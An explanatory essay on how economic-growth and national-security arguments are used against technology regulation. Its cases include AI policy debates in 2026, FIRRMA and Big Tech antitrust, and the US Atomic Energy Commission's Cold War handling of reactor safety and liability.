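# Economic growth and national security as arguments against regulating technology

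## What does it mean to answer a safety demand with jobs or national security?

Economic growth and national security are among the most common arguments against regulating a technology. When someone proposes a rule to prevent a harm, such as a reactor accident or a dangerous AI system, a company, legislator or minister answers that the rule would eliminate jobs, weaken a national industry or help a rival state. Companies and officials made these arguments about nuclear power during the Cold War, encryption software exports in the 1990s, semiconductors and, most recently, artificial intelligence. They were sometimes right, since rules do cost money and countries do lose industries to competitors, so the arguments need to be checked case by case.

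In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow its development so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. The next day, a reporter asked President Trump about slowing or regulating the industry. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", and said he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins." Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails, some safety measures" but did not want to lose the American edge over China, "because that would be a national security threat."

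Trump gave two logically independent answers there. He denied the harm with the phrase "things that won't happen." His other claim, "Whoever wins AI wins," could be true even if every warning about the technology were also true. Johnson gave almost only the second kind of answer, since he granted that AI might "run away" and still raised the competition with China.

In communication research, the classic definition of framing comes from *Framing* (Entman, 1993). To frame a situation is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable), and so promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news, in which a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the moral wrong, and American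 support for the other side was the remedy. What a speaker leaves out of a frame can matter as much as what they include. Entman cites experiments in which most people reversed their choice between two health programmes when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths. This effect helps explain why politicians fight over frames.

A *safety frame* presents a technology as a source of harm that public rules should prevent. A *counterframe* is a reply that changes what the decision is about, without necessarily denying the harm. The *growth counterframe* is that a rule would reduce jobs, investment, exports or competitiveness. The *security counterframe* is that a rule would weaken the nation's defence or help a rival state. Johnson's remark, taken somewhat further than Johnson took it, redefines the problem as a lost advantage, the cause as anything that slows American developers, and the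 remedy as light regulation. Both sides have stock frames available. Nisbet and Scheufele's *A typology of frames specific to science-related issues* lists "economic development/competitiveness" alongside "Pandora's box".

### Denials, cost estimates and design objections

Only some arguments against a rule are counterframes. The closest study of the difference is *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020), which collected twelve arguments used by people who accept that climate change exists but justify doing little about it. It separates these from denial, scepticism about impacts and personal attacks on scientists. One of its examples is a pure growth counterframe from Peter Altmaier, then Germany's economy minister: "we can't allow climate protection to jeopardize prosperity and jobs". Another, closer to a security counterframe, is Trump's description of the Paris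 Agreement as "less about the climate and more about other countries gaining a financial advantage".

Lamb and colleagues drew up their list from their own expertise and refined it against legislative testimony and news coverage, so it shows which arguments people use but does not measure how often they work. They also acknowledge that such arguments often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith. Calling the arguments "delay", however, presupposes that strong climate action is warranted. That presumption is reasonable for climate change, but it does not automatically apply to a technology whose harms are still in dispute, where waiting may be sensible.

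Attacking the motives of people who raise a safety concern is also different from answering them with jobs or national security. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that Trump and his allies dismissed the AI companies' safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. "Overblown" is a claim about the harm and "self-serving" is a claim about the people warning of it, so neither is an argument about jobs or China.

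The line between a counterframe and an ordinary cost estimate is harder to draw, because the growth counterframe usually comes with a cost estimate. Sunstein (2014), who had run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, describes a clear example of an ordinary estimate in *The Limits of Quantification*. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation finalised a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. It expected costs of $546 million to $620 million, but the benefits it could price came to only $265 million to $396 million. It adopted the rule anyway, citing things it could not price, including the anguish of parents who back over their own children. Officials could weigh the cost and still adopt the rule, and the decision was still about the safety of people behind cars.

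A cost estimate becomes a growth counterframe when someone uses it to shift the subject to the country's economic position. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) did this for federal regulation in general. It describes regulation as something that "hampers our global competitiveness", tells agencies to pick at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, and requires the total added cost of new rules in that fiscal year to be "significantly less than zero". Both requirements are subject to other law. The cost calculation leaves out the harm a rule prevents. The order also exempts regulations that concern military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs or immigration functions, so a rule whose sponsors can place it in one of those categories avoids a cap that an ordinary safety rule must meet.

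Someone who objects to a rule's design accepts its goal and names a change that would satisfy them. In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, published a paper against a set of antitrust bills in Congress. According to a summary by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of those companies, one complaint was that a bill restricting mergers would bind American firms but not their foreign rivals. Antitrust law is not safety regulation, but this complaint has the form of a design objection, because legislators could, at least in principle, extend the bill to foreign firms. The association also warned in the paper that the bills would undermine "U.S. tech leadership", and it is not obvious that any change short of dropping them would address that. A fair test is to ask which changes would win the speaker's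 support, since a speaker who cannot name any is probably not objecting to the bill's design.

### The argument in four premises

Most growth and security counterframes are short, and their users leave a good deal unsaid. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The rule slows the technology or taxes it.
2. The slowdown moves jobs, investment or leadership to a rival.
3. That loss is worse than the harm the rule would prevent.
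4. No better design of the rule avoids the loss.

Speakers tend to assert the top half of this list and leave the audience to fill in the rest. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", warned in an interview that overregulation could lose the United States its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty (2026), *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). He mentioned the slowdown and the rival, and his warning is easier to check than most because he gave the size of the lead. A rule that delayed American developers by one month would use up between a ninth and a sixth of it, provided that Chinese developers lost no time.

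Evidence that a rule slows a technology is the easiest to get. Some of it comes from compliance budgets and project schedules, and some from comparing firms the rule covers with firms it doesn't, or firms before and after the rule took effect. A company's forecast of its own costs is also evidence, but the company has a reason to overestimate them.

Showing that the slowdown benefits a rival also requires evidence that the rival can use the opening, which depends on its skills, capital and supplies, and that it is not under similar restraints. For exported goods, the most important factor is *foreign availability*, the extent to which buyers can get a controlled product from another country. Assumptions about the rival's own laws deserve particular suspicion. The AI Now Institute points out that Chinese regulators were moving against Alibaba and Tencent while American companies were warning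 that antitrust enforcement would give China an advantage.

Anyone who claims that the loss from a regulation is worse than the harm it would prevent has to put both in comparable terms. A useful check from Lamb and colleagues is whether the speaker counts the harm from doing nothing. A minister who lists the jobs that could be lost under a rule but omits the accidents that could happen without it has described only one side of the comparison.

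The claim that no better design exists is justified only if somebody has looked for one. Legislators can phase a rule in, limit it to the largest firms, pay for part of the compliance, or make it a *reciprocal rule*, one that binds rivals as well as the country adopting it, usually through a treaty. These options can easily drop out of a debate framed as a choice between regulating and winning. Entman describes a similar narrowing in American news coverage before the 1991 Gulf War, which offered two remedies, war now or sanctions with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait hardly appeared because no leading politician was arguing for it.

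### The break-even chance

The weighing fits in one line. Let H be the harm the rule averts, C the cost of complying with it, q the added chance of losing the lead because of the rule, and L the loss if that happens. H, C and L have to be in the same unit. The rule is worth adopting if

H > C + qL

and the value of q at which the two sides balance is

q = (H − C) / L.

With the invented figures H = 10, C = 2 and L = 400, the break-even q is (10 − 2)/400, or 2%. The rule passes if it raises the chance of losing the lead by less than two percentage points.

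The quantity q includes only the risk that the rule adds. Suppose the country has a 30% chance of losing its lead without the rule and a 31% chance with it. Then q is one percentage point, the right-hand side is 2 + 4 = 6, and the rule passes comfortably. A speaker who argues from the 30% has used the wrong number. This is an easy mistake to make because the danger of losing a race is easier to picture than a single rule's contribution to it.

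The rule also averts less harm (H) than it seems to if the dangerous activity moves abroad and its harm crosses borders. Lamb and colleagues quote the president of the Australian Young Liberals claiming that if Australia stopped emitting, other countries "would simply increase their emissions". Where that is true, displacement reduces H as well as adding qL to the cost.

If someone argues that the lead matters ten times as much, L becomes 4,000 and the break-even q falls to 0.2%. The one-point rise that was acceptable before now counts for 40, against a benefit of 10, although nothing about the rule, the technology or the rival has changed. Nobody can measure a shift of a fifth of a percentage point in the chance that one country will lead a technology ten years from now. Once L is large enough, the evidence about q stops mattering and the choice of L determines the answer. Taken literally,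 "whoever wins AI wins" makes L so large that almost any rule that causes any delay would fail the test.

When a US agency cannot quantify some of a rule's effects, it can use break-even analysis to work out how large the missing number would have to be to change the verdict on the rule. The 2003 federal guidance on regulatory analysis, which Executive Order 14192 ordered back into force, recommends this for unquantified costs as well as benefits. Sunstein argues that the method works best when the agency can set an upper or lower bound on the missing number, and concedes that without one, critics can object that it is little more than a hunch. He has mainly benefits in mind, such as a lower risk of terrorism or financial collapse, because those are what agencies usually fail to quantify. In the national security argument against regulation, the unquantifiable item is a cost.

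Sunstein's suggestions still apply. An official can try to bound L, for instance by estimating what it would cost to win the lead back, or compare it with how much earlier losses of technological leadership harmed other countries. If neither is possible, the official can at least state the condition openly ("this rule is a mistake if it raises the chance of losing the lead by more than 0.2 points"), so that others can see the belief behind the refusal.

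Safety advocates can inflate their side in the same way. Where the feared harm is a catastrophe, H is a small probability times a large loss. For example, a rule that cuts the chance of a disaster costing 4,000 by a quarter of a percentage point has H = 10. If the disaster and the lost lead are about equally bad and compliance is cheap, their size cancels out of the inequality. The comparison then depends on whether the rule lowers the chance of disaster by more than it raises the chance of losing the lead, which is still hard to estimate.

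q can also be negative. If a rule protects the lead, qL becomes a benefit, and a larger L strengthens the case for regulating. With q at −1% and L at 400, the invented rule would be worth its compliance cost even if it averted no harm. The antitrust dispute was over whether q was positive or negative. Yinuo Geng's *What Does It Really Mean to Talk about Tech Competition?*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out both positions. Intelligence officials feared that curbing the largest American firms would open space for Chinese ones. Their opponents held that a crowded market drives innovation and avoids single points of failure. Both camps thought American leadership very valuable but disagreed about whether the bills would weaken or strengthen it, and the essay offers no test that would decide between them.

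Finally, each draft of a rule has its own H, C and q. If L stays at 4,000 and the original draft raises the chance of losing the lead by one percentage point, that draft comes out at 10 − 2 − 40 = −32, so the counterframe is sound against it. A redraft that gives up a fifth of the protection but cuts q to 0.1% comes out at 8 − 2 − 4 = 2, so the counterframe fails.

### Five outcomes

Disputes over a proposed rule end in roughly five ways:

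- Blocked: the rule never takes force, because legislators vote it down, a president vetoes it or an agency withdraws it.
- Delayed: it takes force later than its sponsors proposed, and whatever harm occurs in the interval is part of the price.
- Weakened: it covers the whole industry but demands less, or carries penalties that firms can ignore.
- Riddled with exemptions: the standard survives on paper while the firms or uses behind much of the harm fall outside it.
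- Adopted: it takes force in something close to its proposed form.

One rule can pass through several of these, and the label alone does not show that a counterframe was responsible. Garekar describes a US Congress divided and inactive on AI regulation, but a divided Congress might have passed nothing even if nobody had mentioned China. Better evidence is an official giving the argument as a reason in private papers, or an amendment that closely follows an industry's objection. The right side has not necessarily won when a rule is "adopted", because the country is better off without the rule if all four premises hold.

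## Why do governments accept these arguments?

An official can accept a growth or security argument without being corrupt or gullible. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known explanation for the growth version in his book *Politics and Markets* (1977) and his article "The Market as Prison" (1982). In a market economy the government needs firms to invest and hire but cannot order them to, so it has to make investment attractive. If a reform makes investment less attractive, firms cut back, unemployment rises and the government may fall. As Farrelly (2007) explains in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, the punishment is automatic. No party would double the minimum wage overnight, even if some voters wanted it, because employers would lay off workers and capital would leave. Nobody has to organise this, since each firm is only trying to control its own costs.

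Officials who expect a proposal to hurt the economy may drop it before any company complains. In a passage Blokland quotes in *Politics is no Match for Business*, Lindblom wrote that an official who understands this danger "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured" into deferring to business. Blokland's example is Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a German state of about 2.5 million people that had lost many of its residents since reunification. The factory was to provide 12,000 jobs at first. To make room for it, new zoning plans had to be drawn up, 300 hectares of forest cleared and a railway station moved. Tesla built on provisional permits while environmental reviews and appeals continued. The reviews still delayed the plant, which was due to start production in July 2021 and opened in March 2022.

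Vogel (1987), in *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power*, objected that Lindblom exaggerated how much investment decisions determine economic performance and underestimated politicians' ability to influence those decisions. He added that business people are not the only ones who need inducements to do their jobs. Business also loses many legislative battles. Smith, in *American Business and Political Power*, analysed postwar American lawmaking and found that business lost unless the public was on its side. According to American Affairs, his evidence covered well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The issues that unite business, such as tax rates and air pollution, also attract the most news coverage, which gives politicians a reason to side with voters. His finding therefore applies less to a single firm that wants an obscure exemption.

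Lindblom's idea survives these objections in a weaker form. Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018), in *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, studied policymaking in the Obama administration and concluded that control over the flow of capital often gave business more influence than donations or lobbying did. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, points out that firms also depend on governments. The largest banks in the American market earn most of their money there, so they need American regulators' goodwill as much as the regulators need them. On this view, a threat to invest elsewhere should work better against a small jurisdiction with little to offer than against a government that controls a market the firm depends on.

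When a firm argues that regulation will hurt growth, the firm predicting job losses also decides whether to cut the jobs. Before a Swedish election, the industrialist Jacob Wallenberg warned of "entrepreneurs leaving the country or electing to do other things". The political science site Good Authority cites his remark as a textbook case of Lindblom's point. If investment then falls, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the policy made it unprofitable or whether owners were punishing the government. Officials may not care which it was, because they have to answer for the unemployment figures either way.

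### Reform as a danger to something already won

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman examined two centuries of arguments against reform. He called one recurring type the *jeopardy thesis*, which holds that a reform may be desirable in itself but would endanger an earlier, precious achievement. Opponents of wider voting rights in nineteenth-century Britain said that democracy would endanger liberty, and twentieth-century critics of the welfare state said that it would endanger both liberty and democracy. Peter Altmaier's line about climate protection and prosperity follows this pattern closely and contains the word "jeopardize".

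These arguments suit politicians who do not want to debate a technology's harms, because their audience already values what is supposedly at risk, such as full employment or a technological lead.

However, recognising the form of an argument does not refute it, because some reforms do destroy earlier gains. Hirschman accepted this, and he also described matching habits among reformers, including the claim that disaster is imminent unless the government acts, which safety campaigners often make. In both cases the useful response is to ask how likely the loss is. When the loss is a technological lead, that probability is q in the break-even calculation.

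### Treating a question as one of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory of *securitisation* in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, usually the nation. If the audience accepts this, the government can take emergency measures and skip the bargaining and delay of ordinary politics. "Whoever wins AI wins" is an attempt to securitise AI, and it succeeds only if enough legislators and voters come to treat the race as a matter of survival.

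Politicians have practical reasons to present an issue as a matter of national security. Bauerle Danzman (2025), in *Securitized political economy, investment regulation and business influence in a geoeconomic era*, notes that the label helps to build coalitions across parties, and that the American executive has more freedom to act on security threats than on most other matters. Environmental campaigners have tried to present climate change as a security problem for the same reasons. The weakness of securitization theory is that it explains what follows from acceptance much better than it predicts when an audience will accept a security argument, a question Bauerle Danzman also leaves open.

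Some Americans have made the security argument a general doctrine of technology policy. New America's *The Rise of Techno-Nationalism* defines *techno-nationalism* as the belief that the contest with China is zero-sum and depends on technological superiority, and that national security should outrank domestic concerns in technology policy. Someone who believes both accepts most of the security argument against a rule before anyone proposes it.

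New America opposes the doctrine and argues that it also leads officials to mistake general harms for Chinese ones. When Congress questioned TikTok's chief executive in 2023, members asked about addiction, mental health, privacy and misinformation, which are also problems on American platforms. The proposed remedies restricted TikTok but not its American competitors. This is a good criticism of the remedies for addiction and misinformation, but it is weaker on spying. New America itself reports that Chinese employees of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, spied on American journalists, and a general privacy law might not have removed the risk that came with ByteDance's ownership.

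### Information, secrecy, venue and blame

Officials also accept these arguments because they are hard to check. A company that says a rule would close a factory holds the accounts needed to check the claim. Lawmakers commonly rely on industry for information about the cost and design of regulation, as Bauerle Danzman notes, partly because nobody else has it. A government agency can also hold the evidence for its own claims, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did when it both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety. Legislators can require firms to hand over data or can hire independent experts, but both take time, and hiring experts also costs money.

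Secrecy makes national security arguments harder to check. If an official says that classified intelligence shows a rival is close behind, critics need a security clearance to examine the evidence, and those who have one cannot publish what they find. The official may well be right, and may have good reasons to protect a source. Hearing the evidence in a closed session helps legislators somewhat, but these sessions usually exclude the outside specialists most likely to spot a mistake.

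Which body handles a policy affects which considerations count. According to New America, techno-nationalists want security and intelligence agencies to lead technology policy, or even run it alone, while others would give that role to trade agencies or let civil society take part. In Congress, a sponsor can achieve something similar by attaching a measure to the annual defence authorisation act. Members are reluctant to vote against the whole act, so the measure can pass even if some of them would have opposed it as a separate bill. Sponsors of safety rules can do the same, so the advantage goes to whoever has allies on the defence committees.

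Governments also accept these arguments because officials can be blamed more readily for losing a factory than for relaxing a safety rule. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, another German state, failed to attract the Tesla factory that went to Brandenburg. Blokland describes how the state premier then said she had not taken part in the failed talks, while a former economics minister insisted that she had. When a factory is lost, the number of jobs is known and only a few people could be responsible. An official who relaxes a safety rule may face no blame for years, because the accident may never happen or may happen under a successor. Losing a technological race is vaguer than losing a factory, but it is still easy to picture, with a named rival and a date. The imbalance reverses after a disaster, when the victims are known and the official has to explain why the rule was missing.

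### The investment rules that business could not stop

Business does not always get its way when it appeals to the economy or the national interest. Bauerle Danzman studied why multinational companies had failed to stop governments from restricting cross-border investment, even though most theories of lobbying rank these companies among the most powerful groups in politics.

Her case is the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which Congress passed in 2018 as part of that year's defence authorisation act. It strengthened the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the government body that reviews foreign investments for security risks. Previously, CFIUS reviewed only deals that gave a foreign investor control of an American business, and companies notified it voluntarily. FIRRMA let CFIUS also review smaller stakes in businesses that handle critical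 technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and allowed the government to make some notifications compulsory.

Industry countered that the bill was vague, went beyond security into economic competition, and would hurt growth by depriving advanced technology companies of capital. The bill's supporters responded by questioning the companies' loyalty. Senator John Cornyn said that opponents wanted to preserve the status quo "so they can bolster their bottom line". Representative Robert Pittenger, who sponsored the House version, said that certain American companies had to decide "whose national security they really care about".

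Bauerle Danzman gives three reasons why companies find it hard to fight back in this situation:

- Credibility: a company that explains how much it would lose without Chinese investors also reveals how much it depends on them. The information that normally makes a lobbyist useful now counts as evidence for the rule.
- Reputation: voters and customers may see the company as unpatriotic, and politicians gain by opposing it in public.
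- Uncertain costs: no firm could know whether it would one day want an investor whom the government would block. That made it difficult to decide how much to spend on opposing the bill, or to organise others.

She therefore expects companies to lobby less, act through trade associations, and prefer technical comments to public campaigns. These expectations apply to ordinary commercial firms, not to defence contractors, which have long experience of security politics and often benefit from it.

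FIRRMA largely fits. Only four of the 27 witnesses at seven congressional hearings came from the technology or financial industries. Major business associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, published a joint letter supporting the final bill, although one former official told Bauerle Danzman that industry would have preferred to "kill FIRRMA outright". She also compared lobbying on FIRRMA with lobbying on other economic issues:

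| Issue | Lobbying spending | Share by associations | Separate lobbies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS and FIRRMA | $582 million | 60.8% | 242 |
| Trump's tariffs (sections 232 and 301) | $1.2 billion | 57.4% | 1,265 |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership | $3.3 billion | 47.6% | 1,829 |
| Data security | $4.6 billion | 46.2% | 2,216 |

These figures are the weakest part of her evidence. American disclosure forms give one total per filing, however many issues it covers, so the sums probably overstate spending on any single issue. A trade agreement among a dozen countries also affects far more firms than investment screening does, so it would attract more lobbying even if nobody had mentioned security. Associations' share of the lobbying differed little between FIRRMA and the tariffs, but that is roughly what her theory predicts, because the government justified the tariffs partly on security grounds as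 well.

The content of the bill and the rules that followed are better evidence. Industry won one real concession. The original bill would have let CFIUS review American companies' investments abroad, which an IBM executive testified could become the most economically harmful unilateral trade restriction in decades. Congress removed that power but in exchange wrote wider *export controls* (laws that forbid or license the sale of certain goods or knowledge abroad) into statute, though the Commerce Department, where business had better connections, would run them. The concession lasted until 2023, when President Biden introduced a separate review of outbound investment by executive order.

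Companies then turned to the detailed rules that the Treasury had to write. Of 56 public comments on the draft of the final rules, 43 asked for narrower government powers. The semiconductor industry, one of the law's main targets, mostly stayed out of the process. Thirteen companies commented in their own names, but eight were foreign, and Motorola Solutions was the only major American firm. A biotechnology association supplied the most specific evidence of harm. Its internal data showed that venture funding for American biotech companies fell by 20% after the pilot version of the rules, while funding for European ones rose by a similar amount. The Treasury still kept the compulsory notifications. Bauerle Danzman attributes only one substantive change to the comments, an exemption for medical data with patients' identities removed. The Treasury also added worked examples to make the rules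 clearer.

Bauerle Danzman, who spent a year inside the CFIUS bureaucracy, says a single case cannot definitively test her theory. A firm's silence might also mean that it did not care about the bill, though the former official's account and the 43 critical comments make general indifference unlikely. Protectionism does not explain the outcome well either, since only a handful of commenters, including steel producers and Motorola, asked for stricter rules.

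The case also suggests a correction to the theory of securitisation, because ordinary procedure continued while FIRRMA went through hearings, a long rule-writing process and several rounds of public comment. The change was in who dared to speak and whom lawmakers believed. Companies did make security arguments of their own. The National Venture Capital Association warned that deterring foreign investors would damage national security as well as the economy, since American technological leadership depended on their money. The point was reasonable, but members of Congress and the Treasury had already decided where the threat lay, and a trade association had no standing to overrule them.

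Whether a security argument helps or hurts business therefore depends on how people who can speak for the state use it. Some elected leaders and security officials now repeat AI companies' argument that competition with China is a reason to oppose safety rules. But the same people can also use security arguments against a company's foreign investors or customers. Replying that restrictions would harm growth is then a weak defence, because the government has already said it is willing to lose some investment.

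### Borrowing the state's voice

Companies without that standing can look for people who have it or used to. In 2022 the Senate was considering two antitrust bills, one to stop the largest technology platforms from favouring their own products and one to open Apple's and Google's app stores to competitors. Neither would have broken up a company, but dozens of former national security officials repeated the warning that antitrust reform would help China. Ellis and Frederick (2022) replied to them in *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They cited a Politico report that all twelve former officials who signed a letter giving this warning in September 2021 had ties to large technology companies.

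Those ties are a reason to check the officials' argument, but they do not show that it was wrong. The Heritage reply is strongest on the text of the bills. The platform bill excluded companies controlled by the Chinese government from its protections, and both bills allowed security measures that applied equally to a platform's own products and its competitors'. Ellis and Frederick also denied that the companies were national champions, since Apple assembled nearly all its iPhones in China and earned almost a fifth of its revenue there. To support the view that competition drives innovation, they recalled that AT&T had spent more than twenty years suppressing an answering machine invented in its own laboratory because it feared people would make fewer calls. One example cannot establish such a general claim. Heritage also had its own dispute with the companies over their treatment of speech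 online.

Geng observes in an essay for CSIS that antitrust and national security policy, though they appear to conflict, both give the government more control over how technology companies develop. The companies appealed to national security to keep the government out of their business, while some officials used it to justify export controls and investment screening. Neither bill became law in that Congress, but this alone does not show that the warnings about China stopped them.

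## How did the Cold War race shape nuclear safety rules?

In 1953 Thomas Murray, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), warned that the country was in a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union to develop reactors that generate electricity. If the Soviets won, he said, "power hungry countries will gravitate toward the U.S.S.R." Many officials shared his fear, according to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), an official history. Energy forecasts at the time showed no pressing need for nuclear electricity. The urgency came from Soviet and British progress, and from a wish to show that the science behind the hydrogen bomb could also do some good.

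The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear technology, until then a government monopoly in the United States, to private companies. It gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three duties: to continue making weapons, to promote commercial nuclear power, and to protect the public from its hazards. The AEC therefore had a *dual mandate*, a legal duty both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety. It devoted most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion, as Walker notes in *Containing the Atom* (1992). A single congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, supervised the agency, and the rest of Congress usually approved its recommendations.

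In the mid-1950s the committee mainly complained that the AEC was too slow. In 1956 two of its Democratic members, Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield, introduced a bill requiring the AEC to build six pilot plants of different designs, to develop nuclear electricity "at the maximum possible rate". Supporters of the bill said that the United States was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. Opponents replied that the country still led and that private industry would move faster than the government. Congress narrowly defeated the bill, but both sides had argued for speed. The AEC now had to show that its own approach of relying on private companies was producing reactors.

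Those companies were hesitant because reactors cost far more than coal plants and offered no quick profits. The AEC worried that strict rules would put them off. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby said the great danger was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". His colleagues still considered safety important because they knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry. A good safety rule might therefore speed up nuclear power in the long run.

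Engineers did not yet know how radiation would affect reactor materials over time, or how to limit the public's exposure after a large accident, so nobody could say with confidence which rules were unnecessary. The Atomic Energy Commission therefore judged each application separately and relied heavily on expert opinion. Walker and Wellock conclude that officials found it easier to assume that somebody would solve the safety problems than that somebody would build the reactors.

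### The reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 a consortium led by the Detroit Edison Company applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had much less experience with breeders than with the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The Atomic Energy Commission's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. They also doubted that the company could answer their questions on its proposed schedule.

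In June, while the application was still under review, a congressman accused the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, of achieving little by relying on private industry. Strauss replied that the Detroit company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend the ceremony. The next day Murray, who was asking for research money, revealed what the ACRS had concluded. The Joint Committee demanded the report. The AEC agreed to hand it over only if the committee kept it confidential, and refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy.

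On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to grant a construction permit. They labelled it "conditional" to show that the company still had to settle the safety questions before it could operate the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue one without being satisfied about safety, but he said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

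Vance's remark is unusually direct evidence because he gave delay as a reason for relaxing a safety test while the commissioners were discussing the application. But he did not mention the Soviet Union, and he also thought the chances were "very good" that the company would resolve the doubts. The race influenced the decision less directly, by creating the political pressure on the AEC to produce results. Murray, who had publicised the race more forcefully than his colleagues, cast the only vote against the permit. He evidently believed that the United States could compete with the Soviet Union without approving this reactor yet.

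Several labour unions, including the United Auto Workers, challenged the permit. A federal appeals court ruled for them in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 1961 by seven votes to two. The majority held that the AEC could postpone its full safety finding until the company applied for an operating licence. The unions had argued that the AEC would find it hard to refuse a licence once the company had spent heavily on the plant, but the majority was unwilling to assume that the agency would neglect its duty. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, called this a "lighthearted approach" to a deadly technology.

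The reactor began operating in 1963. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The plate belonged to a safety feature that engineers had added late in the design. The operators shut the reactor down, nobody was hurt, and no dangerous amount of radiation escaped. The plant restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972. The accident showed that the ACRS had been right to think that engineers knew too little about the design, but the other safeguards protected Detroit.

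The permit also led to the first reforms of the AEC. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, asked his staff whether Congress should give promotion and regulation to separate agencies. They advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Anderson instead proposed making the ACRS a statutory body, publishing its reports on licence applications and requiring a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three changes but did not fight them hard, because Anderson attached them to an insurance bill it badly wanted.

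### Liability and the size of an accident

Private insurers would cover up to $60 million of damage per reactor, more than they offered any other industry, but a serious accident could cost far more. The chairman of Consolidated Edison, a New York utility, said his company would build its Indian Point plant but would not load the fuel until somebody solved the insurance problem. A General Electric executive told Congress in 1957 that without government cover the company would stop work on a plant it was building for a Chicago utility.

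These threats are an early example of the investment pressure that Lindblom later described, and they worked quickly. In August 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government insurance to the $60 million available from private insurers and capped the industry's liability for one accident at the combined $560 million. The AEC had at first opposed naming a figure, because nobody could reliably estimate the damage. Anderson chose $500 million "rather arbitrarily", in Walker and Wellock's words, to avoid giving the industry unlimited government cover. The act's main purpose was to get reactors built, but it also guaranteed accident victims some money, and Congress could vote more after a disaster.

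Earlier that year the AEC had published WASH-740, a study by scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory that estimated what a nuclear disaster might do. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* lists the worst case as 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. The Price-Anderson money would have covered 8% of the property damage, leaving nothing for the deaths and injuries.

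The study did not properly calculate how likely such an accident was. The AEC consulted experts, whose guesses ranged from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion per year for each large reactor. Multiplying those guesses by $7 billion in property damage gives an expected loss of between $70,000 and $7 per reactor per year. H, the harm that a safety rule would avert, was therefore uncertain by a factor of 10,000, so an official could use the study to argue for strict rules or for almost none.

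In 1964 Brookhaven began to update the figures, because utilities were ordering much larger reactors and Congress would soon have to decide whether to renew the Price-Anderson Act. The new worst case was 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of property damage. The AEC did not publish it. In 1965 the agency's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the Joint Committee that an accident could do more damage than the 1957 study had estimated, but gave no numbers. Congress extended the act that year and kept the $560 million cap, which was now about 3% of the estimated property damage. The AEC released the documents only in 1973, after critics threatened to sue for them.

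Nuclear power had become a commercial business by 1965, and officials feared that the new, larger figures would hurt it. This mattered more than the AEC's reasonable objection that a worst case without a probability can badly mislead the public, because that objection applied equally to the 1957 estimates, which the AEC had published.

In Britain, the argument for secrecy was that openness might harm nuclear cooperation with the United States. In October 1957 a fire broke out at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, in a reactor that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Radioactive iodine settled on nearby farmland, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from an area of about 200 square miles. Sir William Penney, who had led the development of the British bomb, completed an inquiry within weeks. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published a summary but kept the full report secret.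 He wanted Congress to change American law so that the two countries could resume cooperation on nuclear weapons, and he wrote in his diary that publishing the report as it stood might put this at risk. Congress changed the law in 1958, but the full report stayed closed until 1988. Parliament still passed a licensing law for commercial reactors in 1959, although it exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale.

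### How the AEC lost its dual mandate

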